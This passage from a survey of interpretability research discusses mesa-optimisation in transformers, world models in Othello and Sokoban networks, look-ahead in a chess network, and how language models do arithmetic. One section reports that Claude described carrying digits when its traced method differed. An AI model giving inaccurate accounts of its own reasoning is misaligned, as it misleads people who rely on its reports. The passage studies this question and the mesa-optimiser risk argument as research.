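Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". The speaker in *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, a talk on the sequence experiments, says the team didn't really study language models and calls the setting "very, very toyish". The circuits that Gibson and colleagues traced in 2026 also come from two-layer networks.

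### Layers designed to optimise

If transformers use several layers to fit a model to their context, a layer that fits it in one step should help. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues designed such a layer, called the mesa-layer. It finds the matrix that best maps the keys so far to their values, with a penalty of strength r on large entries, and applies that matrix to the query. When keys and values are single numbers, this is the ridge regression formula, so with a very small r a single mesa-layer outputs 6 in the running example. When r is very large, it behaves like linear attention.

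A network with one softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer outperformed standard transformers with seven attention layers on the sequence tasks. This fits the theory that the standard networks were approximating the same solution, but the evidence is indirect, because a better method for these tasks would outperform the standard networks however they worked.

The original mesa-layer had to process positions one after another, which makes training slow on modern hardware. DeltaNet, a related design, takes just one gradient step at each position. It is in the same family as the Gated DeltaNet layers whose tables Agrawal used as computer memory in Qwenputer. *MesaNet* (2025) tests the mesa-layer on standard benchmarks. In one table of results, a model with mesa-layers was within two points of DeltaNet on 13 of 14 scores and more than four points lower on the other, so solving the fitting problem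 fully made little difference there.

In these models, engineers build the optimiser into the design, so finding one in the trained network is not a discovery. Training determines the keys, values and queries, and therefore what the layer fits.

### Whether these networks are mesa-optimisers

In both papers, von Oswald and colleagues call the trained networks mesa-optimisers. Under Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition, a mesa-optimiser must search for whatever scores well on an explicit objective. The case for the label is that the networks appear to reduce the error of an implicit model step by step, and that nobody programmed them to.

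Critics in online discussions objected that the network does not represent its objective explicitly. The weights contain the result of working out the gradient of squared error, but no separate representation of squared error that could be replaced. To minimise absolute error instead, the network would need a different circuit, because the first step would use only the sign of each y. The prediction in the running example would then be 0.1 × (3 + 6) = 0.9. The critics argued that unless an optimiser is required to represent its objective explicitly, any program would count as one, and so would the bottle cap.

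On this view, a real optimiser is a search that one can give a new target, but it is unclear how easy changing the target has to be. A network might switch between several measures of error in response to an instruction in the prompt, or when someone changed one internal number. People in the discussion disagreed about where to draw the line, and some doubted that a sharp line exists. A one-layer network seems a poor candidate in any case, because it evaluates a single formula and never compares or improves anything. Deeper networks that refine an answer over several layers are better candidates.

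Others objected that the networks don't seek power or consider the consequences of their outputs, which is what made mesa-optimisers worrying. This is a good reason not to be alarmed by the networks, but it doesn't show that they aren't optimising. Gradient descent doesn't consider consequences in the world either, and the 2019 paper gives it as an example of a base optimiser.

These networks optimise the fit between a small model and the examples in the input. In the running example, this means getting w close to 2. The objective doesn't depend on anything that happens after the network gives its answer, and the fitted model disappears with the activations when the prompt ends. The experiments therefore support the 2019 argument's claim that training can produce an inner learning procedure, but they provide no evidence that such procedures acquire goals about the world.

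In one harmless case, the inner objective differs from the intended one. When the networks trained on sequences receive a regression prompt, they still fit every neighbouring pair, including the false example (2, 2). A more powerful optimiser with the same objective would only get closer to the wrong slope of 1.56.

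## Planning and simulated game boards inside trained networks

The learning procedures inside regression networks fit a few numbers to a prompt. Researchers have also looked for networks that model an outside system or search through possible futures before choosing an action. They often use board games and puzzles, because an ordinary program can compute the true state of the game, so they know what to look for in the activations. Theorems about competent agents imply that a good enough player must have information about its game, but not that it represents the board internally or uses such a representation to plan.

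### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who owns each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and nothing in the training data indicated that the tokens were squares on a board. On new games, the network's top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test for memorisation, they trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error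 rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Probes that used only weighted sums were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their 27% error on a network with random weights. Small neural networks used as probes reduced the error to 1.7%, but their error on the random network was about 26%, so the probes were not simply computing the board on their own.

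To check whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different disc on one square, then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They had to repeat the change in several successive layers, because later layers also draw on information from before the change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) likens a transformer's activations to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from.

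With the intervention, the network made an average of 0.12 errors per position over 1,000 positions, counting both missing and illegal moves. Without it, the average was 2.68 errors, judged by the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where it reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network had never seen a game that led to such a board, so it could not have been recalling what usually came next.

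### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the simpler probes failed because they classified discs as black or white, while Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. When the categories were "mine", "yours" and "empty", weighted sums were right 99.6% of the time in the best layer.

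A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and White is about to move. Reading the colour therefore requires comparing whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum with a single threshold cannot do. The earlier probes needed to be neural networks only because they had to convert the network's "mine" and "yours" into black and white.

The new description also made the board easier to change. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" to the activations in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as many as the more complicated method. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02 errors.

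A high probe score can still be misleading if the answer is easy to guess from the input. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared his own probes of Othello-GPT with a baseline program that guessed the board from who had placed each disc and when, without working out which discs had changed colour.

| Method | Black, white or empty | Mine, yours or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from where players put discs | 80% | 81% |
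| Weighted-sum probe | 74% | 99% |
| Neural-network probe | 89% | 98% |

The 74% that once looked like a partial success is worse than the baseline. In the "mine" and "yours" categories, however, the weighted-sum probe closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The network must therefore have information about which discs have changed colour. (Garg trained his probes on fewer positions than Li and colleagues did, which may be why his neural-network probe did worse on black and white.)

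### A board built from local rules

Othello-GPT has a board that affects its moves, but it doesn't update that board as a person would. A person starts with the board after the last move, adds a disc and turns over the trapped ones. In a transformer, a layer can use only the results of earlier layers. If the sixth layer produces the board after move 30, only a later layer can use it to work out the board after move 31. Updating the complete board once per move would take about 60 layers, as Nanda and colleagues point out, and Othello-GPT has eight.

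OthelloGPT seems to rebuild the board at every move from many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Lin and colleagues found in 2024. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", the label for squares held by the player who has just moved. The rule is often right, because the move may well have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 between A4 and D4. But it is wrong if D4 is empty, since nothing is then trapped. Other neurons have to correct such errors, and the network's internal board often changes from layer to layer before it settles. The rule applies only to these squares, so the same pattern elsewhere on the board needs other neurons.

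Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In one layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as a diagonal line of opposing discs with one of the player's own at the end.

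They then switched off the neurons for one pattern and checked whether the network still predicted the move. Outside the central squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.76% where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore carry out part of the computation that the trees describe, but in most positions the probability did not fall this far, so the network must have other ways of finding the move. Singh and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Maar that found circuits for carrying changes of ownership from one move to the next, which don't fit the description of separate rules.

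The objection that Othello-GPT is "just heuristics" is stronger for how it rebuilds the board than for how it then finds legal moves. It rebuilds the board using rules that are often wrong and need correcting, so it can fail when an unusual combination of moves leaves an error uncorrected. A program that turned over the trapped discs one move at a time would not fail this way. A move in Othello is legal if at least one of a fixed list of patterns is present, so a network that checks every pattern is following the rules exactly.

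The network may not always need its simulated board to predict legal moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the board was complete. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Changing the board still changed the predicted moves in these positions, which suggests that the network uses both methods.

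### Tests of coherence

Interventions on single discs don't establish that a network's model of the world is coherent. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that predicting legal moves can also be weak evidence of a world model. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the grid is full, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

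They therefore proposed two tests based on longer continuations. A model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every step a probability above some threshold, usually 1%. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, the model should accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other, and the rules should allow those continuations only where the model accepts them.

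Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for journeys through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. Some learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, and others from random walks. The team also tested Li and colleagues' two Othello networks, one trained on random games and the other on championship games.

| Training data | Legal next step | Same state recognised | Different states told apart |
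|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | about 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Random walks in Manhattan | about 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 95% | 0% | 27% |
| Random Othello | 99.99% | 98% | 100% |

The network trained on the shortest routes scored very well on older measures but coped badly with detours. A probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible. But when software replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 6%. The network trained on random walks still completed 93% of its routes when half of the turns were replaced.

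The original Othello-GPT, trained on random games, passed both tests and hardly suffered from detours, although these results are often cited against world models in general. Random games and walks visit many states that good players and taxi drivers avoid, so a network trained on them gets more practice with unusual situations. The choice of threshold also matters. With a threshold of 0.01% instead of 1%, the random-walk network recognised the same state 79% of the time and still told different states apart 97% of the time. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids such thresholds by using adversarial sequences chosen to expose a model's errors. Two other papers continue this work in controlled settings. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies transformers with multiple world models, and *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*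 (2026) studies how training-data statistics affect what such models represent.

In a second paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers asked whether a network's model of the world helps it learn new tasks. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They found a different formula for each group of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. In three of the five formulas, the force didn't depend on distance.

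In one test using Othello, researchers gave every distinct board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a few labelled games. A network that represents games by their boards should give the same label to two games that end in the same position, and should not systematically give the same label to games that end in different positions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello had not improved the first score, and had made the network more likely to give different boards the same label, especially when those boards allowed the same next moves.

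This result is compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed a board that the network computes while predicting moves. This experiment instead measures which features are easiest to use in further training. Othello-GPT was trained only to find legal moves, so further training may well rely on which moves are legal rather than on the board itself. The network can simulate a board for one purpose without having a general understanding of Othello that it can apply to others.

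### Recognition and search

A network can choose good moves without planning. Suppose a chess position can be won by sacrificing a knight to a pawn and then giving checkmate with a rook. A program that searches would try the sacrifice and several other moves, work out what follows from each, and compare the results, whereas one that relies on recognition might have learned that the sacrifice works in positions of this kind.

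The two are harder to tell apart if the second program has learned the whole sequence as one pattern, as human players do with well-known checkmates. The rook move might then appear in the program's activations even though it never worked out what would happen after the capture. Finding a future move in a network's activations is therefore evidence of look-ahead, but not necessarily of search.

Evidence that a network searches would include at least two candidate plans inside it, some way of scoring them, and a choice that changes when a researcher changes a score. The case would be stronger if the network also did better with more computing time and in situations unlike its training data, because extra time doesn't improve a stored pattern, and the pattern should fail where it doesn't apply.

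### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network alone chooses a move in one forward pass, and still has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer with one position for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine the activations for a particular square.

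They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network didn't. The knight sacrifice above is one of their examples. The knight moves to g6, the pawn captures it, and on the third move the rook goes to h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

For each puzzle, the researchers slightly changed the position, such as by adding or removing a piece, in a way that greatly altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle while copying in the activations for one square from the altered version. In the tenth layer, doing this for the third move's destination would typically cut a 50% probability of the right move to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than this one, the first move's destination and the altered square, the most influential would cut it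 only to about 37%.

The team also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero would cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Another 78 of the network's 360 heads attend along the lines on which knights, bishops or rooks move, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that Leela uses them partly to work out what a piece could do after a future move. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

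This is strong evidence that Leela uses information about a later move when choosing its first, at least in these puzzles. The evidence for search is much weaker, because the experiments tested only the winning line and not whether Leela considered and rejected alternatives. A learned pattern that covers both the sacrifice and the checkmate might produce similar results. The puzzles were also unusual. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the others.

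Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and that it considers several possible sequences of moves instead of just one. Both results varied greatly with the position. Search requires considering several sequences, but the network would also have to choose between them by comparing the positions they lead to.

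Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies puzzles that Leela solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final answer. The paper repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and concludes that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. Leela seems to combine look-ahead with judgements about which moves usually look good.

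### Mazes and Sokoban

Mazes seem an ideal place to look for search, since a solver may have to explore several paths. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, a LessWrong post, describes a project to train small transformers to find the shortest paths through mazes and then look for a search procedure inside them. A 2023 paper on maze-solving transformers reported linear representations of the maze, but these don't show that the networks search. Nor does finding short paths show that a network has a coherent map, since the taxi networks found the shortest route almost every time without one.

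The best evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error, with no planning procedure programmed into it. The network processes the screen several times before each move and carries its activations from one move to the next. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), showing it the first screen ten times before it moves raises the share of levels it solves by 4.7%.

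Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a representation of the network's plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and affects what it does. The plan gets longer and better over the first few steps of a level. During these steps the network sometimes walks in circles, which gives it more time to compute before it touches a box, and the researchers showed that training encourages this. They also got the network to work on levels much larger than those it was trained on.

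*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses probes to read the network's plans. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different plan, the agent followed that plan. The paper also reports evidence of planning in an agent that plays a version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban network of a different design.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains how the network makes these plans. Some of the network's activations form grids, which the paper calls path channels, with one number per square. Each channel stands for a direction, and a high number on a square means that a box there should be pushed that way. Suppose a box is on square 2 of a corridor and its target is on square 6, to the right.

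1. The channel for "right" has a high value on square 2.
2. Pushing the box right would move it to square 3. A small set of weights, called a kernel, encodes this shift and extends the high value to square 3, then to square 4.
3. Another kernel works backwards from the target. A box pushed right onto square 6 must come from square 5, so the high value spreads to square 5 and then to square 4, where the two halves of the path meet.
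4. If a path runs into an obstacle, the network puts a negative value there. The kernels carry this value back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over.

The kernels encode where a box goes when the player pushes it, so they contain a simple model of the game. The network uses this model to build a path, and if the path is blocked, it tries another. It performs better with extra time, and its plans work on larger levels. A rule that only recognised good pushes would explain none of this well. Of the networks discussed here, the evidence of search is strongest for this one.

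The Sokoban network still differs from a conventional chess program, which scores one complete future position after another. It extends paths across the whole grid at once, and the numbers that represent a path also help determine whether the path is kept. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser requires an explicit objective, so whether the network qualifies depends on whether those numbers count as one. The network's design makes this kind of search easier to learn because it applies the same kernels to every square and repeats the calculation many times. Othello-GPT, by contrast, needs separate neurons for the same pattern in different places and has only eight layers in which to use them.

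## Arithmetic and program tracking inside large language models

Researchers who study networks trained on Othello or Sokoban know which game each network has to follow. Large language models learn from text on many subjects, nobody chose a method for them, and researchers can trace only part of their computation. Addition is the best-studied case, and four teams have given different accounts of how a language model works out that 36 + 59 = 95.

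All four studies looked at sums that a model answers without writing out any working. In the models with public weights, a number such as 36 is a single token, so the model doesn't receive its digits separately. The studies of these models roughly agree that a few attention heads copy information about the two numbers to the last position in the prompt, where feed-forward layers in the middle and later parts of the network produce the total.

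### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. The researchers first found a circuit for arithmetic in the 8-billion-weight Llama by copying activations from one problem into another. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with averages, the circuit had a faithfulness of 96%. But the circuit includes most of the feed-forward layers, so this shows where the model does arithmetic but not how.

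The researchers then examined the 200 most influential neurons in each of the later layers, and found that many respond to simple patterns. One neuron, for example, is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Several such neurons can together single out an answer that none of them identifies alone. For 36 + 59, one neuron might raise the scores of answers from 90 to 99, another those of answers ending in 5, and a third those of odd answers. If each adds one point, 95 gets three points, 85 and 93 get two, and 96 gets one.

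Nikankin and colleagues describe the way large language models do arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". Their software matched 91% of the influential neurons to at least one heuristic, although an overlap of just over 60% between the problems that activated a neuron and those the heuristic covered was enough for a match. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and reduced it less on other problems.

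More of these neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes were not due to a shortage of heuristics. But together they raised the score of the correct answer slightly less on the problems it got wrong.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They first found that the models represent a single number by its position on a straight line, where numbers lie in order of size, and on four circles, which the numbers go round once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

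On their account, the models add by combining angles, as small networks trained on modular addition seemed to do. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Steps per circle | 36 | 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

As in the small networks, the extra circles help to separate the answer from its neighbours. The straight line can separate 95 from 195.

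To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum and replaced the activations for the first number with the helix point for a different number. They then measured how much the model's score for the new total rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, which is 86% of the 8.34 rise they got by copying in the other number's real activations. The helix describes each number with nine values, and a standard statistical summary with nine values raised the score by 6.13. But the helix did worse than this summary on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so GPT-J's numbers probably have some structure that the helix leaves out.

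Layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J appear to build the helix for the total, and later layers turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that combines the two angles, the same step that researchers still dispute in the small networks.

### A rough total and a last digit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a second network to imitate Claude's feed-forward layers using 30 million "features", which are usually easier to interpret than neurons. They traced how these features affected one another on a particular prompt, then tested parts of the result by changing activations in Claude itself.

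The trace splits into two paths. On the first, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a total near 92. On the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for a total ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path carries a 1, because a rough total less than 5 away from the true total is enough to identify the right number ending in 5.

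The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in a table of one-digit sums, and Claude uses it even in text that contains no written sum. For example, the feature is active when Claude predicts the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

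### Claude's description of its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as taught in schools. But the trace for this conversation contained the same features as before. Claude's explanation doesn't match anything the researchers found, though the trace is incomplete and can't completely rule out some carrying elsewhere.

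Claude learned to add by predicting correct totals, and learned to explain addition by predicting what people write in explanations. This training doesn't require Claude's explanation to match its method. Claude would probably have described the method taught in school whatever method it had used, so even a correct description would have been little evidence of how it adds.

Steps that a model writes before its answer may be better evidence, because the model can use them in later forward passes. Researchers still have to check that the answer depends on these steps, for instance by changing one and seeing whether the answer changes.

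### Six months after August

Language models represent the months as points on a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B nevertheless works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition rather than by moving halfway round the circle. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It handles weekdays and hours in the same way.

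Researchers used distributed alignment search to find the part of the activations that holds the total, then copied it from one kind of question to another. Copying it from 6 + 8 into a question about months made Llama answer "February". Copying it from a question about August into an ordinary sum made Llama answer 14, or sometimes 114. More than 60% of swaps from months to sums gave the predicted number or that number plus 100, and none gave a month. The correct total also appeared in 63% of swaps from questions Llama had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October". In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month, such as 30 into June.

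The circle of months was therefore a poor guide to how the model did the addition. Probes could find the circle at the word "August", but they could not reliably find one for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition in layer 18.

For addition, layer 18 relies mostly on 28 neurons, 0.2% of its total. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, one for each of six circles, and the outputs of each group add up to a vector pointing to the total's position on that group's circle. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons in the group for odd and even numbers, the model gave more probability to the numbers or months on either side of the right answer.

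These neurons may also explain how Llama combines the angles. Each neuron in Llama's feed-forward layers multiplies two values computed from its input. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, on questions about months, weekdays and hours, one value depended on the starting point and the other on the number to add. The trigonometric identities for adding angles need products of this kind. But in ordinary sums, both values depended on both numbers. GPT-J's feed-forward layers don't multiply values in this way, so GPT-J must combine the angles differently. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not work out how it turns 14 into February.

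### Whether the four accounts conflict

| Account | Models | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and 70B | Switch off the neurons for one heuristic | Accuracy falls by 29 points from 95% where the heuristic applies |
| Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Replace a number with its point on the helix | 86% of the effect of real activations, in GPT-J |
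| Two paths (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Swap one last-digit feature for another | The last digit changes as predicted, in a single example |
| Shared addition (Feucht and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Keep only 28 neurons in layer 18 | Accuracy falls from 95% to 86% |

The studies measure different things, so their results can't be used to rank the accounts. The accounts also overlap. A neuron that is active whenever the total ends in 5 is a heuristic, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, like positions on a circle with ten steps, and it could be part of Claude's last-digit path. A neuron that is active for totals from 90 to 99 could likewise help with the rough total. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both the heuristics study and the helix study, so the same network can fit both descriptions.

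The disagreement is about how well the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe many unrelated rules that each push the answer in roughly the right direction. If the outputs of the neurons in each group always add up to the correct angle, however, the neurons jointly follow one general rule, as the gates of an adding circuit do. The evidence from layer 18 favours the second view for Llama. The imperfections still matter, because GPT-J gets only 80.5% of two-digit sums right and Llama3.1-8B gets 98.0%.

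This method is probably best described as an approximate algorithm built out of heuristics. A complete table of last digits combined with a good enough estimate of the total is a general method for adding two-digit numbers, but it would not extend easily to long ones. The estimate must always be less than 5 away from the total, so for a 20-digit total it would have to be correct to about 19 digits.

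### Rhymes chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found a different kind of computation when Claude wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude's second line ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, rather than only when it reached the rhyme.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Claude end the next line with "habit" instead. Adding a "green" feature made it end the line with "green". The same change had no effect at other positions. In a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended its line with the added word, either "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases.

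This is strong evidence that Claude sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance and writes towards it. It also looks more like search than what was found in the chess network Leela, because two candidate words were active at once and suppressing one led Claude to use the other. But the researchers did not find Claude comparing the lines that each word would lead to, so it may simply recognise a word that rhymes and suits the subject. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so either Claude doesn't always plan or their method misses some plans.

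### Following a series of shuffles

To follow a story, a game or a program, a model may have to keep track of something that changes repeatedly. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied this with the cup problem, using three or five objects. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the arrangement after every shuffle in a sequence of 100. Some models had already been trained on ordinary text, and others started from random weights.

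A model that applied one shuffle per layer would need 100 layers for 100 shuffles, while combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs would take only seven rounds. To tell such methods apart, the researchers changed the first shuffle, then restored the original activations at one layer for a stretch of positions starting from the first. If the original answer returned, that stretch still held the information that later layers needed. With pairing, information about the first shuffle travels twice as far at each layer, so the stretch needed to restore the answer doubles in length with each layer.

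The models fell into two main groups. One showed this doubling pattern. The other first computed whether the shuffles so far amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out 60 of the 120 arrangements of five objects. These models then found the right arrangement among the rest by a procedure that also resembled pairing. Some of their attention heads focused on the odd shuffles, as counting them would require.

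Which method a model learned depended largely on chance, and two training runs that differed only in the order of the examples could produce different methods. Models of both kinds were accurate up to roughly the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly, though those that relied on pairing alone usually handled longer sequences than the others. The second method is clearly a mixture, because it uses a partial rule, counting swaps, to narrow the choices for a more general procedure.

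Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation. The models give the right arrangement after shuffle 99 and after shuffle 100, but they don't appear to work out the second from the first. Chalmers's definition requires each state to cause the next, so these models produce a simulator's answers without implementing the simulator. The activation patterns match what each method would produce, but another method might produce them too. It is also unknown whether language models use either method to follow a story or a program.

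Many real systems have several parts that affect one another. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that a network can track a chain of such parts, each depending on the ones before it, by giving each part its own block of layers.

### Symbols inside the activations

To predict what a program will return, a model must track which value each name refers to. Studies of code models such as CWM mostly measured this by checking the models' outputs. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the names and values in the activations.

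They started from the problem of order. If a network represented a sentence by adding up one list of numbers per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same. The solution they tested pairs each item, called a filler, with its position, called a role. Suppose that A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, the role "first" is (1, 0) and the role "second" is (0, 1). Then CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while AC becomes (1, 3). In the general formula, every filler f and role r is a list of numbers, and the representation is

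E = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b.

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. W and b can stretch, rotate and shift the result, so the structure may be invisible in the raw numbers.

Their method, DISCOVER, fits this formula to a network's activations, replaces the activations with the formula's output, and checks whether the network still answers correctly. They applied it most thoroughly to GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. In the code task, the prompt defines two functions, "change" and "alter", and two short lists, x and y. If "change" puts a Q at the front of a list and y is S, M, V, then change(y) returns Q, S, M, V.

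McCoy and colleagues replaced the activations for the changing part of the prompt in every layer. With roles designed for each task, such as "second letter of the list called x", the average accuracy stayed within 2.4 points of the model's own on all six tasks. They could also edit the program by changing the activations. Edits that called the other function gave the right new output in 95% of cases, and edits that switched to the other list did so in 96%. Across 31 kinds of edit on the six tasks, the average success rate was 90%.

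These edits are strong evidence that GPT-OSS uses something close to this structure when it reads a short program, but they provide much less evidence about how it runs one. The formula adds separate contributions from each item in the prompt, so it has no obvious way to apply a function to a list. GPT-OSS probably does that at later positions, whose activations the researchers did not edit.

The researchers also supplied the roles, using ordinary software to decide, for example, that a letter is the second item in list x. Making that decision already takes some understanding of the program. There is good evidence that the formula does not fit merely because the roles are flexible enough to fit almost anything. In tests on small networks that rearranged letters, a scheme with 729 roles fitted worse than one with 21. The formula also worked for many combinations of filler and role that were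 left out when fitting it. Arithmetic was the exception among the six tasks, and the formula may simply have stored a separate pattern there for each number in each position.

The code task is weak evidence that GPT-OSS is an interpreter. New definitions in the prompt change what the model computes, as the fourth claim requires. But the programs make only simple changes to lists of up to three letters, and the model may have learned each of these operations separately.

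### How much of a model the explanations cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even then, they say, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their examples show that Claude can plan a rhyme or add numbers along two paths, but not how often it does so.

The accounts of addition explain a larger share of a much narrower behaviour. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the outputs of 99% of GPT-J's neurons with averages, the model still answered 80% of their prompts correctly. Replacing the inputs to the remaining 1% with values from a formula based on the helix preserved about 75% of that performance. These results explain much of how GPT-J adds two small numbers, but not what the other neurons do on other tasks.

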